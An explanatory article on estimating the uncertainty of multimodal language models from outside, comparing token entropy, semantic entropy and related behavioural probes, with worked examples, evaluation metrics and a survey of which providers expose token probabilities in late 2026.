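# Black-box uncertainty estimation for multimodal language models: token entropy and behavioural probes

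## What does it mean to estimate a multimodal model's uncertainty from the outside?

Estimating a language model's uncertainty means giving each of its answers a score that tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong. Multimodal language models take in something besides text. A vision-language model reads an image and a written question and answers in text, and an audio-language model does the same with a sound recording. Both state wrong answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) note in *Walking Through Uncertainty* that audio-language models do this especially when the recording is ambiguous, incomplete or insufficient to settle the question.

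Someone who runs a model on their own machines can inspect its internals for signs of uncertainty, but a customer of a commercial service usually has to rely on its outputs. If the provider returns token probabilities, the customer can estimate token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the next token. Otherwise, the customer can use behavioural probes, which infer uncertainty from how the model answers repeated inputs, changed inputs or follow-up questions.

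### From picture to answer

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words, averaging about four characters) and looks up a stored vector for each one. Images need a separate neural network, called an encoder. In the most common design, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each patch, and another small network converts these vectors to the format of the text vectors. For sound, software usually first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time, and an audio encoder then computes vectors for short stretches of it. The language model processes the image or sound vectors and the text vectors as one sequence, and it receives none of the detail that the encoder lost.

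The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has hundreds of thousands of entries in the vision-language models that Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) describe in *The Cost of Reasoning*. A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model gives "willow" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "tit" 0.95, the probability of the answer "willow tit" is 0.57.

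Google's *Content generation parameters* describes two settings that shape the sampling rule, temperature and top-p. Temperature controls the randomness of the choice. At 0 the system always takes the most probable token, although slight variation between runs remains possible, and higher values give more varied text. Top-p excludes the least probable tokens. With three tokens at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a top-p of 0.5, the third token can never appear because the first two already add up to 0.5. Someone who repeats a question and counts the answers is therefore observing the model's probabilities after this trimming, which can make the model look more certain than its raw probabilities would.

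### Levels of access

White-box access means having the model's weights and internal activations as well as its output. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read output text. Grey-box access is black-box access plus the probabilities of the output tokens. Papers use these terms differently. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses only two levels and counts any method that needs token probabilities as white-box.

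Grey-box access also exposes only part of the model's probability distribution. The interface described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, returns the logarithm of each output token's probability (its "logprob") and the logprobs of at most five likely alternatives at each position. A customer can see how probable each output token was, but can only approximate token entropy, because the exact value requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

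### Which providers return token probabilities in late 2026

The most capable commercial models mostly do not return token probabilities. Many of them now reason first, writing out intermediate steps before they commit to an answer, and at OpenAI the availability of token probabilities depends on whether this reasoning is turned off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the request for log probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, which rules out token probabilities for both. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The wording implies that these three return probabilities when they answer without reasoning, though the guide does not guarantee it. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user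 forum, a developer quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log probabilities.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability parameters as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty, with no exception for any model or mode. The page directs developers to substitutes in Anthropic's own interface for several other missing features, but not for log probabilities.

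Google, by contrast, offered log probabilities for a while. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for the Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities but the two newer models did not, and was told that this was intended for all 3.x models. Since 18 September 2026, the 2.5 models have been open only to customers who had actively used them before, according to Google's changelog for the Gemini interface (Google, 2026). The changelog entry for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, does not mention log probabilities.

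Providers have also been withdrawing control over sampling, which affects anyone who wants to repeat a question and see how the answers vary. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons, Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and Google deprecated temperature and top-p in July 2026. Much of the research assumes that users can set the temperature freely. Kuan and colleagues, for instance, took the answer to be graded at a temperature of 0.1 and then drew ten more at 1.0 to measure the spread, which nobody can do on GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model.

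Direct comparisons between token entropy and behavioural probes come largely from open-weight models, which researchers can download and inspect. Welch and colleagues used vision-language models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Kuan and colleagues used three open audio-language models. It is hard to check whether the findings carry over to the strongest commercial systems, because those systems do not expose token entropy. Audio research is further limited because some leading models do not accept audio. For example, OpenAI lists only text and images as inputs for *GPT-6 Astra*.

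### Three reasons to doubt one answer

Suppose someone photographs a small brown bird with a black cap and asks a vision-language model, "What species is the bird?" In Britain the candidates include the marsh tit and the willow tit, which look very alike. One of the better clues is a pale panel on the willow tit's folded wing.

The model may be unsure because the photograph is blurred and the wing is in shadow, so the panel does not show and an ornithologist would hesitate too. Statisticians call doubt that comes from the image itself aleatoric. Or the panel may be in plain view, but the model has never learned what it signifies. That doubt is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would remove it. Or the picture may be good and the model well informed, but two birds are sitting on the branch, one of each species, and nobody has said which is "the bird". Doubt caused by an unclear question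 fits neither label well.

In all three situations, the model might answer "willow tit" half the time and "marsh tit" the other half. A single uncertainty score usually mixes the sources of uncertainty together, so it would be equally high in each case. That is tolerable for deciding whether to trust the answer, but the score is much less useful for deciding what to do next, because the remedies are, respectively, a better photograph, a better-informed model and a clearer question. The mixture also complicates testing. If a benchmark's answer key lists one bird and the model correctly names the other, the grader records an error that has little to do with the model's perception or knowledge.

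A model can also lack knowledge without showing uncertainty. If it has seen the name "marsh tit" more often, it may give that answer every time, with high probability, and be wrong. A score based on the spread across possible answers will not flag this confident error.

Multimodal models can also fail when the alignment between modalities breaks down, which Wang and Zhang list among the sources of uncertainty that text-only models do not have. In such cases the image is clear and the model may have all the knowledge it needs, but its answer follows the language prior, the reply it would favour from the text alone. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025) link some wrong answers to this insensitivity to the input and point out that the resulting errors have low entropy. They designed *FESTA*, a black-box method for vision and audio models, partly to catch such errors.

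### Answering some questions and declining others

The main practical use for an uncertainty score is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a model identifies 700 of 1,000 bird photographs correctly, its risk is 30 per cent at full coverage. If a threshold reduces this to 600 answers, of which 540 are right, coverage falls to 60 per cent and risk to 10 per cent. Wang and Zhang mention sending unanswered questions to a stronger model, an external check or a human expert. Bhattacharya and colleagues see the strongest case for abstention in tasks where models are often wrong and in fields such as medicine and finance, where mistakes have serious consequences. Choosing the threshold generally requires questions with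 known answers.

A score can be good in two different senses here. It ranks well if wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones. It is calibrated if its numbers can be read as probabilities: among answers given a confidence of 0.8, to take the example that Wang and Zhang use, about 80 per cent should be correct. (Confidence is uncertainty turned upside down, and papers switch freely between the two.)

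Good calibration and good ranking do not guarantee each other. If a model is 70 per cent accurate and a score assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain, because it is the same for every answer. A score that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values removes every error. Entropies are not probabilities of being right and can exceed 1, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are calibrated until they have been converted. For selective prediction, Welch and colleagues therefore treat ranking as the main test and report calibration only as a supplement. A doctor who reads "80 per cent sure" on a screen, however, needs that number to be calibrated.

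### Measuring how well a score ranks

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives five answers. The two wrong ones have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the three right ones have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores above all three right answers, and the one at 0.2 scores above only the right answer at 0.1, so the wrong answer scores higher in four of the six pairs. The AUROC is that fraction, about 0.67. A tie would count as half a pair. Doubling or squaring all five scores would leave the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order.

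AUROC values from small test sets can be imprecise. Bhattacharya and colleagues evaluated on sets of 143, 100 and 300 questions. With 100 questions, 30 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.06 by the standard approximation, so a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 on a set of that size is very weak evidence that one method is better.

AUROC does not directly show what a user gains by abstaining. Researchers show this with an accuracy-after-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as they discard answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. Here is the curve for the same five answers, beside the one that a perfect ranking would give.

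| Answers kept | Accuracy when the score decides | Accuracy with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Discarding answers at random would leave accuracy at 0.60 on average. Kuan and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which is easy to interpret but depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time gets a large area even from an uninformative score, so they also report the original accuracy.

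The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is meant to remove the effect of the model's accuracy from the comparison. It divides the score's gain over random rejection by the gain from a perfect ranking, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means perfect. Welch and colleagues compute it from areas between curves of the error rate, which is equivalent because the error rate is one minus the accuracy. A rough version for the five answers adds up the gaps above 0.60 in the table, which gives about 0.52 for the score and 1.35 for the perfect ranking, a ratio of 0.38. Most of the 0.52 comes from the bottom row, where only one answer remains and happens to be right. Curves of this kind are least stable at that end, so a PRR from a small test set can depend on a handful of answers there.

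## What does token entropy measure, and why might it miss errors?

Token entropy puts a number on the spread of a model's next-token probabilities. Let pₜ(v) be the probability of token v at position t, given the image or sound, the question and the answer so far. The entropy at that position is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 if one token has probability 1, and 0.69 (ln 2) if two tokens have probability 0.5 each. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

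### From tokens to answers

Most answers have more than one token, so a user needs a rule for combining the values at each position into one score. Suppose a model answers "It is a willow tit", and each word is one token. At the fourth position, the model assigns "willow" and "marsh" a probability of 0.5 each. At the other four positions, it assigns 0.99 to the word it writes and 0.01 to one alternative. The table shows the common scores for this answer, where T is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token the model writes at position t.

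| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | H₁ | 0.06 |
| First-token top probability | maxᵥ p₁(v) | 0.99 |
| Mean token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ | 0.18 |
| Maximum token entropy | maxₜ Hₜ | 0.69 |
| Minimum top probability | minₜ maxᵥ pₜ(v) | 0.50 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ) | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | exp(negative log-likelihood / T) | 1.16 |

The model is undecided between two species, but both first-token scores indicate near-certainty because the species name comes three words later. The mean is also fairly low because it averages the uncertain word with four that the model is sure of. The maximum reflects the uncertainty about the species, but it would also rise if the model hesitated between "It is" and "This is", which doesn't affect the species. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the first-token, mean and maximum entropies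 are identical. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, told their models to output the option letter first, which lets a first-token score capture the decision.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written, from negative log-likelihood and perplexity, which depend on which token it wrote. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever one the model picks, but the negative log-likelihood is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the other.

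Papers also compute entropy differently, which affects comparisons between their numbers. Grace and Wang divide first-token entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to get a value between 0 and 1. With 200,000 tokens, an even split between two species scores only 0.06, although the ranking of answers stays the same. *Don't Blink* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that reason, uses only the 20 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add to 1. A grey-box user could do the same with the few alternatives an interface returns, but this usually understates the entropy when many tokens share the remaining probability.

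Temperature has a larger effect. Lowering it sharpens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes roughly 0.98 to 0.02, and the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.09. Seifi and colleagues therefore generate the answer at 0.1 and run the model again at 1.0 to measure entropy. The second run may produce different words, which changes all the later probabilities, so their score can describe a different answer from the one they grade. They treat that divergence as part of the signal.

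### Sequence entropy and confusing names

Sequence entropy uses several sampled answers instead of one. If a model samples K answers to the same input, and P(aₖ) is the probability of the k-th answer, the estimate is

−(1/K) Σₖ ln P(aₖ)

which is the average negative log-likelihood. For the willow tit example it would approach 0.92 with many samples. That is the sum of the entropies at the five positions, assuming that the rare alternative words do not affect the later probabilities.

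Because every extra token adds to the negative log-likelihood, long answers tend to look more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that dividing by length amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes reasonable. Papers also differ in how they divide. Welch and colleagues compute a per-token average for each answer and then average across answers, while Kuan and colleagues divide the total over all answers by the total number of tokens. For a one-token answer with a negative log-likelihood of 0.7 and a ten-token answer with 1.0, the first method gives 0.40 and the second 0.15.

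Sequence entropy does not compare the sampled answers with each other. Welch and colleagues warn that it can be low even when the answers differ, if each one has a high probability. This effect is limited when the model answers directly, because the probabilities of different answers to the same input cannot add up to more than 1. Two answers with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. But dividing by length can hide the disagreement. If both answers are twenty tokens long, 0.69 becomes 0.03. The warning is more serious for models that reason first, because the probability of each answer then depends on its own chain of reasoning, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

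The term "predictive entropy" adds to the confusion because papers use it for three different quantities. Kuan and colleagues use it for sequence entropy, which they class as a token-level method. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, use it for mean token entropy. Bhattacharya and colleagues use it for the spread of a model's answers over the available options, which they estimate by sampling and without token probabilities. A claim that predictive entropy misses errors may therefore concern any of the three.

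### Access and wording

The simplest objection to token entropy is that many users cannot compute it, because providers do not give them the token probabilities. Bhattacharya and colleagues make this point about closed models, and it holds for the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. It is a good reason to look for other methods, but it does not affect how well entropy would rank errors if the probabilities were available.

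A second objection is that token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. If a model is equally likely to answer "willow tit", "a willow tit" or "it's a willow tit", the entropy over these three strings is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. All three name the same bird, so the entropy over meanings is zero. Kuhn and colleagues give a similar example for the capital of France. With "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over meanings. They proposed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy, so that differences in wording alone don't increase it.

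This objection assumes that the model can phrase its answer freely. If it must choose from a fixed list, each option has its own meaning, and Bhattacharya and colleagues show that semantic entropy reduces to ordinary entropy over the options. Even in free text, variation in wording does not necessarily make the entropy ranking of answers less reliable. If it added 1.10 nats to every answer's entropy, the order would stay the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when some questions allow many more phrasings than others, for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right.

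### Calibration after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model that continues text to follow requests. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that it may make token probabilities less well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions that listed the options. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, point out that this finding applies to models before instruction tuning. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of text-only multiple-choice questions and found that the probability of the chosen option was consistently too high.

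Poorly calibrated probabilities can still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Plaut and colleagues found that the probabilities of the more accurate models helped to identify errors. The top probability separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and prompt for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the four least accurate.

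That pattern supports another claim by Bhattacharya and colleagues, that entropy becomes less useful for abstention on tasks where accuracy is low. However, Plaut and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, so their results do not support the claim that calibration also worsens as performance falls. Plaut and colleagues' questions had no images or sound, so their study does not show whether the ranking holds when the answer depends on an image or a sound.

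### Predictable text and missing evidence

The objection most specific to multimodal models is that entropy measures how predictable the answer is in its context, not whether the image or sound supports it. The image is part of the context, so a model that uses it well should produce more spread-out probabilities for a blurred photograph than for a clear one. But entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they come from the picture or from patterns in language.

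Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The entropy is

−(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats

A wrong answer and a right answer with the same token probabilities have the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. A few confident errors are unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on one in a hundred answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.99. Such errors become a serious problem when they are much more common than the probabilities imply.

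Research suggests that confident errors are not rare in language models. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9 to 43 per cent of such errors are made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

When the input includes images or sound, a model can be confidently wrong in another way. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, give the example of a picture of a blue orange paired with the question "what color is the orange?" A model may confidently answer "orange", whatever the picture shows, because that is the usual answer.

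This produces low entropy only when the image has little influence on the answer and the text strongly favours one answer. If the question were "What colour is the car?", several colours would be plausible without the picture, so the entropy of a model that ignored it could be high. Entropy would then correctly flag the answer, even though the model had not used the image.

Park and colleagues tested the effect on ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with images that fit common knowledge and images that contradict it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on the ordinary images and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on the contradictory ones. This is probably because the wrong answers on the contradictory images were often the ones common knowledge suggests, which come with low entropy, while a right answer required the model to follow the image instead. The dataset's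 designers chose questions to provoke this conflict, so the result shows how entropy can fail but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

### How much models rely on the text alone

Tests that remove the image or sound give a rough idea of how strong language priors are. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight audio-language models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. On average, the models kept 60 to 72 per cent of their accuracy without sound. Some questions reveal the answer in their wording, such as one that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

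Those percentages overstate the effect, because random guessing gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. On one benchmark, average accuracy was 68.6 per cent with sound and 44.6 per cent without. Without sound, the models therefore kept 45 per cent of their advantage over the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The same calculation gives 29 and 42 per cent on the other two benchmarks, so the text still plays a considerable role.

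Leading commercial models behave similarly with images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images, though this figure again includes lucky guesses.

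A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, and the output alone is not enough to tell whether it did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is absent. If the two match, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed the answer the model already expected.

A music experiment in *Don't CLAP* (2026) comes closer to separating these possibilities. Qwen2-Audio had to choose which caption fitted a recording. When the captions differed in which instrument started first, the model was correct on 92 per cent of the pairs where its choice from the captions alone was right, but on only 38 per cent of the pairs where that choice was wrong. Hearing the recording mostly did not correct a wrong choice. When the captions differed in timbre, the quality of the sound, the figures were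 65 and 62 per cent, so the choice from the captions alone hardly mattered. A single model's reliance on text can evidently vary between tasks.

A language prior can also produce right answers. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) describes a question with a ten-second recording of a whistled tune and four nursery rhymes as options. After further training, a model correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb", but it made the same choice when silence replaced the recording. When the researchers reworded the question, the model answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" to both the tune and the silence, but only if the wording mentioned a nursery rhyme or a children's song. By the benchmark's standard, an uncertainty score is correct if it treats "Mary Had a Little Lamb" as a safe answer, even though the whistling played no part in the model's choice.

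There is also evidence that models usually rely more on the image when they are confident. Hoche and colleagues compared models' internal representations with and without the image, and found that it made a larger difference for correct, confident answers than for incorrect, uncertain ones. This suggests that low entropy is often a good sign. But the comparison combines correctness with confidence, so it does not show how much the image influences confident errors.

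### FESTA's attention argument

Bhattacharya and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how a model could fail to react to its input. It concerns a single attention head, a component that updates the vector for one token by mixing in information from other tokens. For token i, the head computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(Qᵢ · Kⱼ / √d)

Vⱼ is the "value" vector that token j contributes, and αᵢⱼ is its weight, which depends on how well token i's "query" vector Qᵢ matches token j's "key" vector Kⱼ. d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

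Suppose the question "Is the cat to the left of the car?" becomes "Is the cat to the right of the car?" This is a complementary change, since the correct answer should flip. Their Theorem A.4 divides the input into the tokens that change and those that stay the same, and considers two conditions under which the head's output would barely change.

In the first, missing attention, the head gives the changed tokens far less weight than the others. If "left" and "right" each receive a weight of 0.01, swapping them changes only a hundredth of the mixture. In the second, over-reliance on the prior, the keys and values are nearly the same whatever the input. If every value vector is close to one fixed vector, any weighted average of them is too. According to the theorem, the output and the prediction stay about the same in both cases, even though the correct answer has changed.

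The paper describes this argument as a proof sketch, and it rests on assumed conditions. It does not show that real models meet them, and the second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The first condition must also hold after the word changes, because the new word has a new key and could attract more attention. Even a small change in one head's output could reverse a close decision, or grow as it passes through the many heads and layers of a full model. The theorem gives no bound on how large the change can be before the answer flips.

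*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives some support for the first condition. It reports that answer tokens in leading vision-language models give only a small fraction of their attention to image tokens. This is relevant when a test changes the image. FESTA's main image tests changed the question instead, so attention to the altered words is what matters there.

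The theorem also leaves out entropy. A model whose head does not react to a change could give one answer a probability of 0.99 both before and after the change, or it could split its probability evenly between two answers both times. Entropy would be low only in the first case. To explain confident errors, the argument must also assume that the model strongly favours a single wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the input.

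## What does asking the same question many times reveal?

Repeating a question lets a user with black-box access estimate the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. At a temperature of 1 and without top-p trimming, an answer with a probability of 0.6 should appear about six times in ten. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built an error detector on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

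### From ten answers to one score

Farquhar and colleagues ask each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and change only the random seed. They also sample one answer at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer, and grade that one.

The next step is to group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. The test takes the question into account, so "Paris", as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", entails "The capital of France is Paris". A separate language model judges entailment. It can be a small model trained for the purpose, such as DeBERTa, or a general one, and the team settled on GPT-3.5. Software compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches, which takes at most 45 comparisons for ten answers.

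Suppose a vision-language model names the bird in a photograph ten times. It answers "willow tit" five times, "It's a willow tit" once, "marsh tit" three times and "coal tit" once, which makes groups of six, three and one. Agreement is the share of the largest group, 0.6. Discrete semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to all the shares:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

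Semantic entropy uses the model's own probabilities instead of the shares. It adds up the probabilities of the different wordings in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If the four wordings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.04, the group totals before rescaling are 0.58, 0.30 and 0.04, and the semantic entropy is 0.79.

| Score | What it needs | Access | Value in the example |
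|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Size of the largest group | Black-box | 0.60 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Sizes of all the groups | Black-box | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups and token probabilities | Grey-box | 0.79 |

Farquhar and colleagues introduced the discrete version because GPT-4 did not return token probabilities when they ran their experiments. The discrete version performed about as well as the original on open models, where they could compute both.

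Agreement and discrete semantic entropy usually rank questions the same way, but they can differ. If ten answers split five to five, agreement is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If they split into one group of six and four single answers, agreement rises to 0.6, which suggests less uncertainty, but entropy also rises, to 1.23, which suggests more.

The term "semantic entropy" also refers to more than one formula. Wang and Zhang use it for the version based on counts. Kuhn and colleagues' original estimate averages −ln P over the groups with equal weights, whereas the later formula weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the equal-weight formula gives 1.20 and the later one gives 0.33.

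As Wang and Zhang point out, all these scores measure how unstable the model is on a given input, not directly how reliable the particular answer a user receives is. If nine samples are "willow tit" and the low-temperature answer is "marsh tit", the score shows low uncertainty because the samples agree on a different answer from the one the user receives. A user can avoid this mismatch by using the most common sampled answer as the final one, which is also the obvious choice with commercial models that no longer accept a low temperature.

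### Grouping mistakes and long answers

The entailment check is fairly accurate on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their check was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. Some of the remaining cases are a matter of judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". These answers agree for most purposes, but entailment runs only from the date to the year, so they went into separate groups and the model looked uncertain.

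Images add a complication because the entailment model usually reads only text. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a version of DeBERTa to compare answers about pictures. "The one on the left" and "the one with the pale wing" may refer to the same bird in the photograph, but the words alone don't show it.

Longer answers are harder to group. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of a text model's answers and the number of groups they formed. Newer models tend to write longer answers. The two newer models they tested averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words per answer on common question sets, against 2.3 for the older Llama 2. If all ten answers end up in groups of their own, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, regardless of their content. If this happens often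 in a question set, many questions will tie at the top of the ranking.

For whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single factual claims. A language model writes questions to which each claim would be the answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score ranked false claims above true ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. The same approach could in principle apply to long descriptions of an image, though it would take several extra calls per claim.

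### Using the distance between answers

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different groups, with no measure of how close their meanings are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it therefore separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". A model whose answers vary between "apple" and "granny smith" is much less uncertain about what is in the picture than one whose answers vary between "apple" and "house".

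Their method, kernel language entropy, works on a table of similarities between every pair of answers. An entailment model supplies the similarities, and a mathematical transformation turns them into a "kernel", a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal adds up to 1. The score is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy. For two answers with similarity s, a simple kernel is

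K = ½ [[1, s], [s, 1]]

and its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If "apple" and "house" have a similarity of 0.1, the entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum of ln 2. If "apple" and "granny smith" have a similarity of 0.8, it drops to 0.33. Discrete semantic entropy would be 0.69 for both pairs. The method doesn't need token probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the matrix algebra. Their semantic nearest neighbour entropy for n answers is

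−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ is a constant that sets how quickly the influence of less similar answers fades. The inner sum is large when an answer has close neighbours among the others, and the minus sign makes the score low in that case. They prove that discrete semantic entropy is a special case: it results if f has one fixed value for answers in the same group and minus infinity for all other pairs. The basic version needs only text, and a second version weights the answers by their token probabilities.

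Measuring distances between answers makes the estimate depend on wording again, which semantic entropy was meant to prevent. A similarity measure will usually rate "willow tit" and "it's a willow tit" as close but not identical. Ta and colleagues show that the average over all pairwise distances is then above zero even when the answers agree. They therefore group the answers first and measure distances only between one representative of each group. Nikitin and colleagues offer a variant of their kernel that also works on groups. As with token entropy, wording harms the ranking only when its effect varies between questions, which is likely when some answers are a single word and others are sentences.

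Distances help on some models and hurt on others. Ta and colleagues tested five vision-language models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. The nearest-neighbour score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on three models, one of them by only 0.001, and the kernel score did on two. In some cases, the similarity measure mattered more than the formula. For Qwen2.5-VL, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.65 when a general sentence-embedding model measured similarity and 0.74 when an entailment model did.

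### Separating ambiguity from contradiction

A related proposal separates answers that merely vary from answers that contradict each other. In their 2026 AAAI paper, *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, Shi, Yue and colleagues argue that discrete semantic entropy does not distinguish the two because it depends mostly on the number of groups. In their opening example, compatible answers have an entropy of 1.52 bits and contradictory ones only 0.97 bits, which are the values for five answers split two-two-one and three-two, respectively.

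Their method pairs ten slightly blurred copies of the image with ten paraphrases of the question, instead of repeating an identical question. It takes one answer to each pair at a temperature of 0.1, so the variation comes from the changed inputs. After grouping the answers by two-way entailment, it measures how similar each answer is to each group. It then combines these similarities using Dempster–Shafer theory, in which each source of evidence spreads a total "mass" of 1 over the possibilities and can leave part of it uncommitted.

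Let pₖ be the share of an answer's similarity that goes to group k. The uncommitted mass is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum, and group k receives pₖ times whatever remains. An answer that is equally similar to every group therefore commits to none of them. The method then computes two quantities:

- Belief divergence averages the masses of the answers in each group and adds up the distances between these averages over all pairs of groups. It is meant to capture ambiguity.
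- Belief conflict takes two answers from different groups and multiplies the mass that one puts on a group by the mass that the other puts on every other group. It averages these products over all such pairs and is meant to capture contradiction.

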